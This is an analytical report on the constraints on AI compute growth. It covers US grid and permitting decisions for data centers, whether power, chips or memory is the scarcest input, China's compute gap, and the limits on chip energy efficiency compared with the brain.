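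### Federal rules for large users

A data center needs decisions from both FERC and the states. FERC regulates wholesale power and long-distance transmission, while the states regulate what retail customers pay and which power plants companies can build. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. The orders covered faster studies, clearer costs, on-site generation and new services for customers that can reduce their demand. FERC left it to the states to prevent costs from shifting between retail customers. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, as the law firm Foley points out in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

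FERC has separately told PJM to offer three new services to data centers built beside power plants. A site that makes most of its own electricity could reserve a smaller amount from the grid, or accept power only when there is some to spare. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* suggests that these options could help developers avoid expensive grid upgrades and long delays. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes how FERC then set rates and terms for the services. Troutman Energy Report also notes that FERC approved faster and conditional connections for large users of the Southwest Power Pool in the central United States.

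PJM's own plan for large users would have let it cut power to data centers that had not arranged matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected most of it on October 9 because the cuts intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. PJM and other operators filed new proposals on November 16, including PJM's one-year study process, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

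PJM also wants to buy new generating capacity outside its usual auctions. In September FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. According to Troutman Energy Report, the issues still to be settled include how to divide the costs.

### The Texas permit freeze

Texas had been one of the easiest states to build data centers in, but on August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the state's main grid. On September 21, he also ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Abbott wrote that the freeze will last until the grid operator and the state water board finish auditing planned projects' power and water use, ownership and tax breaks. Cobler links the change to anger in Texas communities over rapid construction, ahead of Abbott's November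 reelection bid.

The freeze therefore began in September, and the October news concerned its enforcement. Two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The agency told the Texas Tribune that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Days later it suspended the permits it had issued since the order and shut down its automatic filing system (Sundeen, 2026, *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits*). The suspension covered 17 construction permits (Tom's Hardware, *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*).

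According to RGV Business Journal's *Abbott freezes all state permits for data centers* (2026), the freeze also halts off-grid projects. A developer with its own gas plant can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but it still needs a state air permit.

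## Whether power, chips or memory limits construction

A late grid connection holds back AI only if the chips are ready before the connection is. Companies also wait for chips, for the memory inside them and for electricians to wire the buildings. Because each chip needs a set amount of power, the scarcest input limits how much computing capacity comes online.

### Signs of a shortage

| Sign | If power is scarcer | If chips are scarcer |
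|---|---|---|
| Idle stock | Chips in storage | Powered halls with empty racks |
| How operators run their chips | Slower, to fit more on the same power | Faster, even at a high cost in power |
| Longest waits | Grid connections, transformers, turbines | Chip and memory factories |
| Highest premiums | Powered buildings, early connections | Chips and memory |

A rented GPU is already installed in a powered building, so a shortage of either chips or powered buildings raises the rent. High GPU rents therefore do not show which of the two is short.

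How operators run their chips is more informative. Meta's plan to slow its GPUs and install more of them makes sense only if power is harder to get than chips. Patel describes the opposite choice, which is to run each chip at higher power. AI chips draw about one watt per square millimeter of silicon, and doubling that might raise performance by only 20%. A company would do this only if it had spare power and could not get more chips.

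Some order backlogs are better evidence than others. Requests for grid connections include many projects that nobody will build, and GE Vernova told investors in 2025 that only a small portion of its turbine backlog came from data centers. NVIDIA's orders at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, are firmer because NVIDIA commits to pay for them even if its plans change.

A low price is weak evidence that an input is plentiful, for chips as well as for grid connections. Patel notes that TSMC has not raised its prices much despite the shortage.

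### The case that power is the limit

The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, who spoke on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman in late 2025. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports that Nadella called power the company's biggest issue, ahead of chip supply. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) concluded that Microsoft could not power its own data centers. The full quotation is less specific, because Nadella said he lacked "warm shells," or finished buildings with power and cooling ready for servers, and construction delays can cause that shortage as easily as a late substation can. He also did not say how many chips were idle.

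Microsoft was still short of computing capacity in 2026. In July it was giving capacity to its own Copilot assistant before its cloud customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). In October it disclosed that outside suppliers had postponed some GPU capacity until the first half of 2027. It cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion, to $170 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*). It spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, against a forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Late chips, late power and unfinished buildings would each cause such delays, so these reports do not show whether the problem Nadella described had continued.

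Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, predicted in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, pointing to its faster growth in electric power. Gillett quotes Huang as saying that every future data center will be "power-limited," and Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. These executives know their own projects well, but Epoch AI points out that companies that can get power at a premium still have a reason to complain, because they would rather pay less.

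Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the main obstacle is connecting new data centers and power plants to the grid. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, cite International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years and that waits for critical grid parts have doubled in three years. These figures support the claim that grids are slow, but they would show that the grid is the main limit only if the waits were longer than those for chips, after allowing for companies that build their own power plants.

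### The case that power adds months

In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power bottlenecks would add "months — but not years" to construction. Total US power supply has barely grown in four decades. Epoch AI thinks this is because Americans didn't need more power, though many people take it as proof that the country cannot build. Electricity prices were roughly flat over the previous twenty years after inflation, and they would have risen if demand had outrun supply.

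Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to need 30–80 GW by 2030 and tested whether the country could supply 100 GW. That is about 10% of peak US capacity, so supply would have to grow by 2–3% a year, a rate last seen in the 1980s. Epoch AI judged this feasible because AI chips cost about ten times as much as the power to run them, so their buyers can afford expensive ways to get power without waiting for the grid.

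Flat electricity prices in the past are good evidence that there was no shortage, but they show little about how fast suppliers can respond to a sudden jump in demand. Wholesale prices have since risen sharply in some regions. Very little of the planned on-site power is running, but plants that take two to four years to build would not be finished yet.

Epoch AI and Gillett disagree less than they seem to. A developer facing a five-year wait for a grid connection may start on gas power after two or three years, shortly after the building is ready. The data center then opens only months late, even though its grid connection is delayed by years.

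### The case that chip factories are the limit

In March 2026 Patel argued that the main shortage was moving from power back to chips. Amazon has built a data center in eight months, but a chip factory takes two to three years. Patel expects a shortage of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold chipmaking machines, in 2026 and 2027. By 2028 or 2029 he expects a shortage of the machines themselves, particularly the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a chip.

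Patel estimates how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt of IT power in a year. With Rubin, NVIDIA's latest generation, a gigawatt requires about 55,000 of the most advanced silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Another 6,000 wafers of an older type and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes

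75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

so a gigawatt needs about three and a half machines. Chipmakers have 250 to 300 already. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 machines, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year.

The three and a half EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion. Like electricity, EUV machines are a small part of the cost, but a shortage of them can delay the whole project. ASML cannot quickly make more because it relies on specialist suppliers, such as the lens maker Carl Zeiss, that have not planned for such growth.

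The 200 GW figure is a ceiling, because reaching it would require every machine to work only on AI chips. It is seven to ten times the 20–30 GW that Patel gives for 2026. With cooling and losses, 200 GW of chips would need about 250 GW of electricity supply. If the United States kept its share of AI data centers, which is more than 70%, it would have to add about 175 GW every year, over four times the generating capacity it added in 2024.

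Patel thinks power can keep up. He counts more than 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, and suggests that batteries and plants for peak hours could free another 200 GW on the existing grid. But that spare capacity is available only once, and little more than a year of American data center growth at the ceiling set by EUV machines would use it up. EUV machines would therefore be the limit in 2030 only if power supply had first grown enormously. If the country reached Epoch AI's total of 100 GW by 2030, it would need to add only 20–25 GW a year, far too little for ASML's supply of EUV machines to be the limit.

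Patel's evidence about 2026 is stronger. Google did not have enough of its own TPU chips to fill its data centers, so it also installed many NVIDIA GPUs. When it asked TSMC for more TPUs, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. Google had space and power but too few of its preferred chips, the reverse of Nadella's problem.

Data centers were running late too, including some at Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Patel calls labor a major constraint. About 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, and at that rate building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers. The United States has around 800,000 electricians, and Patel expects their wages to double or triple. He also expects companies to save labor by having Asian factories assemble whole rows of servers with the power and cooling equipment attached.

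### The memory shortage

AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory chips stacked to deliver data faster. By Patel's figures, one stack of the newest kind moves about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory connected along the same edge of the chip would move at most 0.13 terabytes a second, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. HBM also needs three to four times as much silicon per bit, so every extra gigabyte for AI displaces three or four gigabytes for phones and computers.

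Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built hardly any factories. They have since started some, but Patel does not expect much output from the new factories until late 2027 or 2028. By March 2026, memory prices had roughly tripled in a year, and memory accounted for about 30% of the $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026.

The memory shortage has continued. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites estimates from the market research firm IDC that AI orders and supply agreements already take up about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments of both phones and computers to fall by about 14%, with a further fall in 2027. Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licenses fell 22% in the year to September.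 Nadella blamed the cost of memory and storage, according to Wheatley's *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (2026).

Phone sales have held up better than Patel predicted in March, when he thought they might drop 27% in 2026, from 1.1 billion to 800 million. That leaves more memory for AI companies to bid away from phone makers. For AI companies, the shortage is partly a matter of cost. If memory is 30% of the cost of a $50 billion data center, it costs $15 billion, and another doubling in price would add another $15 billion. The expensive gas plant that Patel considers affordable adds only about $2 billion per gigawatt. But AI companies cannot completely overcome the shortage by paying more, because factories need time to switch to HBM and suppliers have already promised much of their output.

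### China as a test case

China has plenty of power but too few advanced chips. It generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. Yew and Wen report that it plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI warns that this "electron gap" threatens America's lead in AI. If power were the main limit everywhere, China should have some of the world's largest AI data centers.

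*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has about as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest data center by this measure. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper figure is only about 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye estimated each building's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, looked for moving fans and water vapor to tell which buildings were running, and inferred the likely chips from Huawei's chip sales. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

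Less efficient chips explain only part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 170 MW, compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2 in June. The American site therefore has about 5.6 times the power. It also gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each watt, and multiplied together, these account for the 14-fold difference. With chips as efficient as NVIDIA's, Horinger would still have only about 18% of Colossus 2's capacity.

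A lack of electricity probably does not explain the rest. The cooling equipment on Horinger's four completed AI buildings could support 286 MW, but Epoch AI expects them to use only 216 MW once the last one opens in December. It bases this on reports that about a quarter of the racks in the area are empty. Empty racks in powered buildings suggest a chip shortage, although weak demand could also cause them.

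Huawei's total output points the same way. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If they draw as much power as the chips at Horinger, all of them running nonstop would use about 20 billion kWh a year, or 0.2% of China's electricity. NVIDIA will make 5.9 million much faster chips, so Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing capacity, as Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

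Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips that year use slower memory, and Huawei intends them for processing users' prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing replies. If Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

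US export controls cause much of this shortage. They restrict China's access to NVIDIA's best chips and to the machines needed to make its own, so Chinese companies cannot solve the problem by paying more. China's experience therefore shows that abundant power cannot make up for missing chips, but it is weak evidence of how much power matters to an American company that can buy as many chips as it has the power to run.

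Comparing only sites inside China also understates the computing power Chinese companies can use. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*, these companies have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad in 2026, more than Huawei's entire output for the year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will therefore prefer Western chips whenever they can get them.

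Looser export controls would be a better test of China's power advantage. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that wants to keep the controls, considers the export of three million H200s, an improved version of the H100. These chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. If each needed 1.3 kW, as an H100 does, together they would need about 4 GW. China plans to add around 100 GW a year from non-renewable sources alone, or about 4 GW every two weeks.

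### Different years and places

| Place and time | Scarcest input | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, late 2025 | Finished buildings with power | Nadella's account of chips in storage |
| Meta's 150 MW site | Power | A plan to run GPUs slower and install more |
| Google, early 2026 | Its own TPU chips | NVIDIA GPUs filling the space, TSMC sold out |
| Huawei, 2026 | High-bandwidth memory | Half of its chips using slower memory |

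These cases are compatible. Chip and memory factories probably limit how much AI computing capacity the world can add in 2026, while power affects where companies can install it and how soon. TSMC sold out its capacity, and memory prices tripled. If power limited the world total, companies would be postponing chip orders, and TSMC and the memory makers would have capacity to spare. Companies may still have ordered more chips than they will be able to power, in which case the excess will pile up later.

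Gillett calls electricity the primary bottleneck in the United States in 2026, while Patel says it is chips. Counts of chips in storage and of empty powered racks would settle the disagreement, but companies do not publish them. The factory backlogs support Patel's view for the country as a whole, though Meta's design shows that electricity can be the primary bottleneck at a particular site.

Power could become the main limit again from 2028, when new memory factories open and chip production rises. Patel and Epoch AI both expect American power supply to keep up, but this depends on gas plants and other on-site projects that are mostly still at the planning stage. Elon Musk predicts that China will eventually far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply. A commenter on the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake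 the United States after 2030 if it learns to make EUV machines. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of these machines until after 2030, so a chip shortage will probably keep China from fully using its power advantage this decade.

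## How power and hardware efficiency drive compute growth

A company that cannot get more power can still do more calculation if its next chips do more with each watt. Four factors determine how much calculation a data center does:

calculation (FLOP) = power (W) × energy efficiency (FLOP/J) × time (s) × fraction of peak performance achieved

Efficiency figures assume that chips run at their rated speed. The last factor corrects for the time chips spend waiting for data or for each other. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites 45–55% of peak performance for GPU clusters.

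xAI's Grok 3 model, for example, took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the US power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, reports that xAI used at least 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak power of 150 MW. At their rated speed, those chips do about 660 billion operations for each joule the site uses. If they achieved 45% of that speed, training took about 104 days, or 9 million seconds:

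150 million W × 660 billion FLOP/J × 9 million s × 0.45 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

### How much growth comes from buying more power

Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The power needed for a frontier training run has grown 2.2-fold a year, and the energy efficiency of leading AI chips about 1.4-fold. That leaves

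5 ÷ 2.2 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.6

so longer training runs and better use of the chips must together have added about 60% a year. Training runs have lengthened by 26–50% a year, depending on which models Epoch AI counts. The small remainder could be a higher fraction of peak performance, or an error in one of the rates, which come from different sets of models. With compute growth at the low end of the interval, longer runs would explain all of it.

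Counting doublings shows how much each factor contributed. Fivefold annual growth is 2.3 doublings a year, and 2.2-fold annual growth in power accounts for 1.1 of them, or about half. By the same measure, power accounts for a larger share of the growth in computing capacity, which does not depend on how long a run lasts.

| What grew | Compute, per year | Power, per year | Power's share of the doublings |
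|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | 5× | 2.2× | 49% |
| Largest single data center, since 2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× | 70% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 2× | 76% |

(The last row uses rates from Epoch AI's study of supercomputers.)

Individual models show the same pattern. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. Training Grok 3 took about 20 times as much compute and 7 times as much power, so the increase in power accounts for nearly two-thirds of the doublings in compute between the two models.

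Companies cannot keep lengthening their training runs at the past rate. A 100-day run that grew by 26% a year would last 318 days after five years, and competitors would release several newer models before it finished. EPRI expects growth in duration to slow to 10–20% a year. To keep compute growing at the same rate, companies would then have to increase power faster, by up to 2.9-fold a year, and the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4–16 GW. EPRI cautions that companies might accept slower growth in compute instead.

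Funding could limit compute growth before power does. The cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a run that costs $250 million today would cost about $130 billion in five years.

### Extrapolating to the world's electricity

The world's AI chips needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The world generates roughly 31 trillion kWh of electricity a year, an average of about 3,500 GW. If AI's power capacity doubled every year, it would pass that level in late 2032.

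| End of year | AI power capacity, doubling yearly | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | Peak demand in New York State, 31 GW |
| 2027 | 120 GW | |
| 2029 | 480 GW | Average US generation, about 477 GW |
| 2031 | 1,920 GW | |
| 2032 | 3,840 GW | Average world generation, about 3,500 GW |

The date when AI would need all the world's electricity depends only slightly on the assumptions. AI data centers draw perhaps two-thirds of their capacity on average, which would delay the date by about seven months. The yearly doubling of power also applies to training clusters, and AI's total power use may be growing more slowly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Because chips become 40% more efficient each year, each year's new chips need 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. If AI's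 total power use grew at that rate, it would equal the world's electricity supply in early 2034.

Doubling is unlikely to continue past about 2029. Doubling again in 2030 would require another 480 GW, nearly twice what chipmakers could supply even if every EUV machine in Patel's estimate were used only for AI chips. At Epoch AI's construction costs, the new data centers would cost about $15 trillion, while Epoch AI estimates current AI capital spending at almost $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030 requires growth of only 27% a year.

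A leading AI company's compute can grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while if the company takes a larger share of it. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so its share could double about three times before reaching 100%. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as the total.

If power stopped growing, a 40% yearly gain in efficiency would still double compute about every two years, compared with every 5.2 months for frontier training compute now. New power plants would raise the slower rate only a little at this scale. If world generation grew by 3% a year from a total of 3,500 GW and AI took the entire increase, AI would gain about 100 GW of average power a year.

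### How chips become more efficient

The estimate of a 40% annual improvement in energy efficiency comes from nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, and its confidence interval is 30–60%. A broader set of 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023 improved by 26% a year. Recent chips fit either rate. NVIDIA's B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so performance per watt rose about 60% in two years, or 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU is 67% more efficient than the chip it replaced just over a year earlier.

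Smaller transistors have driven much of the long-run improvement in energy efficiency, because they need less charge to switch on and off. This source of improvement is running out. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 nanometers to 38 by 2037. (CMOS is the type of circuit in almost all modern chips.) The wires between transistors have improved even less. A centimeter of wire takes about as much charge as it did in 2007, and wires now probably use more of a chip's energy than transistors do.

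Lower-precision arithmetic saves energy by using fewer binary digits, or bits, for each number. The size of a simple multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes about 300 transistors, while multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 4,800. EPRI calculates from chip specifications that moving from 16 bits to 8 would at most double efficiency, less than the fourfold gain that circuit size alone would suggest. A likely reason is that much of the energy goes to moving numbers around, and that energy falls only in proportion to the number of bits. Developers can also halve the number of bits only a few times, since a number needs at least one bit.

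Fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip uses about 500 times as much energy as doing one operation with it. By the figures in Ho and colleagues' paper, the operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), while reading each of the number's 16 bits takes about 5,000. Engineers save energy by placing memory closer to the processor and by using each number many times before fetching another. Serving many users at once also saves energy, because the chip reads the model's parameters once and applies them to every request.

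Specialized chips devote less of their hardware to everything except arithmetic. An H100 still has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs.

### Landauer's bound and the limit for today's type of chip

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves only one possibility. The physical disorder that the bit loses has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is

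*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At about room temperature, 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Litowitz and colleagues compare this bound with the energy an AI model uses to write a token. They count 12 bits per token, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10^−20 joules, and estimate actual use at 1.8 joules, about 5 × 10^19 times as much. This ratio greatly overstates the savings possible from better chips. A model does about a trillion operations to produce one token, and each operation erases many bits, so the minimum for the whole calculation is far above the minimum for its 12-bit result. Closing most of the gap would require producing the same token with far less calculation.

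Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit. They counted the energy for switching transistors and charging wires in a single 4-bit operation:

*E* = *n* × *q* + *n* × *c* × *l* × *V*^2

Here *n* is the number of transistors that switch, each with one wire, and *q* is the energy per switch. The second term covers wires of length *l*, with capacitance *c* per unit length (the charge they take per volt), at supply voltage *V*. For *n* they used 30 to 3,000. The other ranges are their estimates of how far engineers could improve on current chips.

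| Quantity | Current chips | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10^−16 to 10^−13 J | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 J |
| Wire capacitance, picofarads per cm | about 2 | 0.2–2 |
| Wire length per transistor | about 240 nm | 12.5–190 nm |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1–0.6 V |

The energy per switch stays at least ten times Landauer's bound because a transistor that used less would flip at random too often. The theoretical minimum voltage is 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubted that a complex chip could work reliably at that level.

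Thousands of random combinations drawn from these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 16 to convert to 16-bit operations gives about 2.9 × 10^14, or roughly 200 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, which puts the possible improvement between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

The B200 has since achieved part of that improvement, leaving about a 130-fold gain possible at 16 bits. Chips have also moved toward lower precision, where the gap looks wider. A state-of-the-art rack performs about 4 trillion operations per joule, and if those are 4-bit operations, the limit is about 1,100 times higher. The gap is wider partly because the rack's figure includes its processors and network. The rest of the difference is probably because real chips gain less from low precision than the division by 16 assumes.

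Starting from the H100 in late 2022, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years at 40% a year and 23 years at 26%. Efficiency would then stop improving between 2038 and 2046, or as early as about 2034 under the low estimate of a 40-fold improvement. The limit applies only to digital chips that keep memory and logic apart and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Ho and colleagues left out reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, as well as analog chips and chips that calculate inside their memory.

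Electricity could become a larger share of compute costs long before chips reach the limit. Ho and colleagues point out that energy efficiency sets a minimum price for compute, however cheap chips become. Since 2023, computing power per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year, slightly faster than computing power per watt. If both rates lasted five more years, electricity prices held steady, and other equipment got cheaper as fast as chips, electricity would rise from 7% to about 9% of a data center's yearly cost.

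### Hardware efficiency and the price of capability

AI is getting cheaper much faster than chips are getting more efficient. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

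A 13-fold fall in a year is 3.7 halvings, and gains in chip performance per dollar account for less than a sixth of them. Much of the rest comes from software. Developers train smaller models to do what larger ones did and serve more requests on the same chip. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Competition also lowers prices, without saving energy. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach it can briefly charge a premium.

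Other methods show slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Using about 21,000 posted prices, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that the price of a token from a model of constant quality roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. Zhu's figure describes the market more broadly than Roodman and Bye's, which describes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough.

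Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens per task rose faster than the price per token fell. This result is sensitive to how one measures quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moved Zhu's index by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of its total decline. Still, the result helps explain how total spending and electricity use can grow while each unit of AI output gets cheaper.

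### Why efficiency has not reduced electricity use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile in new industries. Litowitz and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a leading model in January 2025 at about a tenth of the usual price. EPRI notes that every large American cloud company then announced big increases in AI spending for the year. Many of those increases might have come anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence that cheaper models caused them.

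Jevons' mechanism needs some adjustment for AI because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Doubling the computation done per joule cuts that cost by only about 3.5%. Even if a 1% fall in price raised demand by 1.2%, compute use would rise by only about 4%, and electricity use would fall by 48%. Lower electricity costs per operation therefore cannot by themselves explain why total electricity use has grown.

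More efficient hardware can drive compute growth in two ways. New chips usually provide more compute per dollar as well as per watt, and together with better software they make AI cheap and capable enough for new uses. A company with a fixed grid connection will also use any power it saves to run more chips, whatever happens to prices. EPRI similarly argues that a breakthrough in hardware efficiency could speed up compute growth instead of slowing the growth of power demand, especially if power is scarce.

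### When efficiency could lower demand

Electricity use falls only when efficiency improves faster than the amount of computing grows. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, tested when that might happen in the United States by adding AI to a long-term model of energy and the economy. Without efficiency gains, the model projects that AI data centers will use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, around 10% of the country's electricity.

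Kim and colleagues then tested two scenarios for efficiency gains. In the rapid scenario, efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and electricity use falls so low that they call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test. In the slow scenario, efficiency improves by about 11% a year, or 180% per decade, and electricity use falls by less.

Varying the assumption about how people respond to prices across a wide range changed electricity use by no more than 5%. Income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for AI computing grows when the economy grows by 1%, matters much more. Raising it from the base value of 2.5% to 3.5% increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%. Moderate values are enough for growing demand to outweigh efficiency on the slow path, but only very high values are enough on the rapid path.

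Computing grows much more slowly in the model than it does today. The base case holds efficiency fixed, so a doubling of electricity use between 2030 and 2050 means that computing grows by about 3.5% a year. The computing power of newly sold AI chips currently grows by about 150% a year. The rapid path looks implausible mainly because it combines efficiency gains close to today's with far slower growth in demand. At current rates of efficiency improvement, AI's electricity use would start to fall only if growth in computing dropped below 26–40% a year.

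## What brain-level efficiency would change

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 draws up to 700. Comparing their efficiency requires an estimate of how much calculation the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. An H100 can do 16-bit arithmetic at almost exactly that rate. By this estimate, the brain does as much calculation as the chip on about one thirty-fifth of the power.

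### How large the gap is

Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s by 20 watts gives the brain an efficiency of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100. NVIDIA lists its newest chip, Rubin, at 4 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second and says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of them. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts each chip's power at roughly 1.8 kW, based on pre-release guidance.

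| Hardware | Arithmetic | FLOP per joule | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 35× |
| Rubin chip | 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 22× |
| Whole Rubin site | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 31× |
| Whole Rubin site | 8-bit | 7 × 10^12 | 7× |
| Whole Rubin site | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 | 4× |

(The site figures assume that every GPU runs at its rated speed.)

It is unclear which row is the fairest comparison. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) points out that biological computing is analog, which makes it hard to express in FLOP, let alone in FLOP of a given number of bits.

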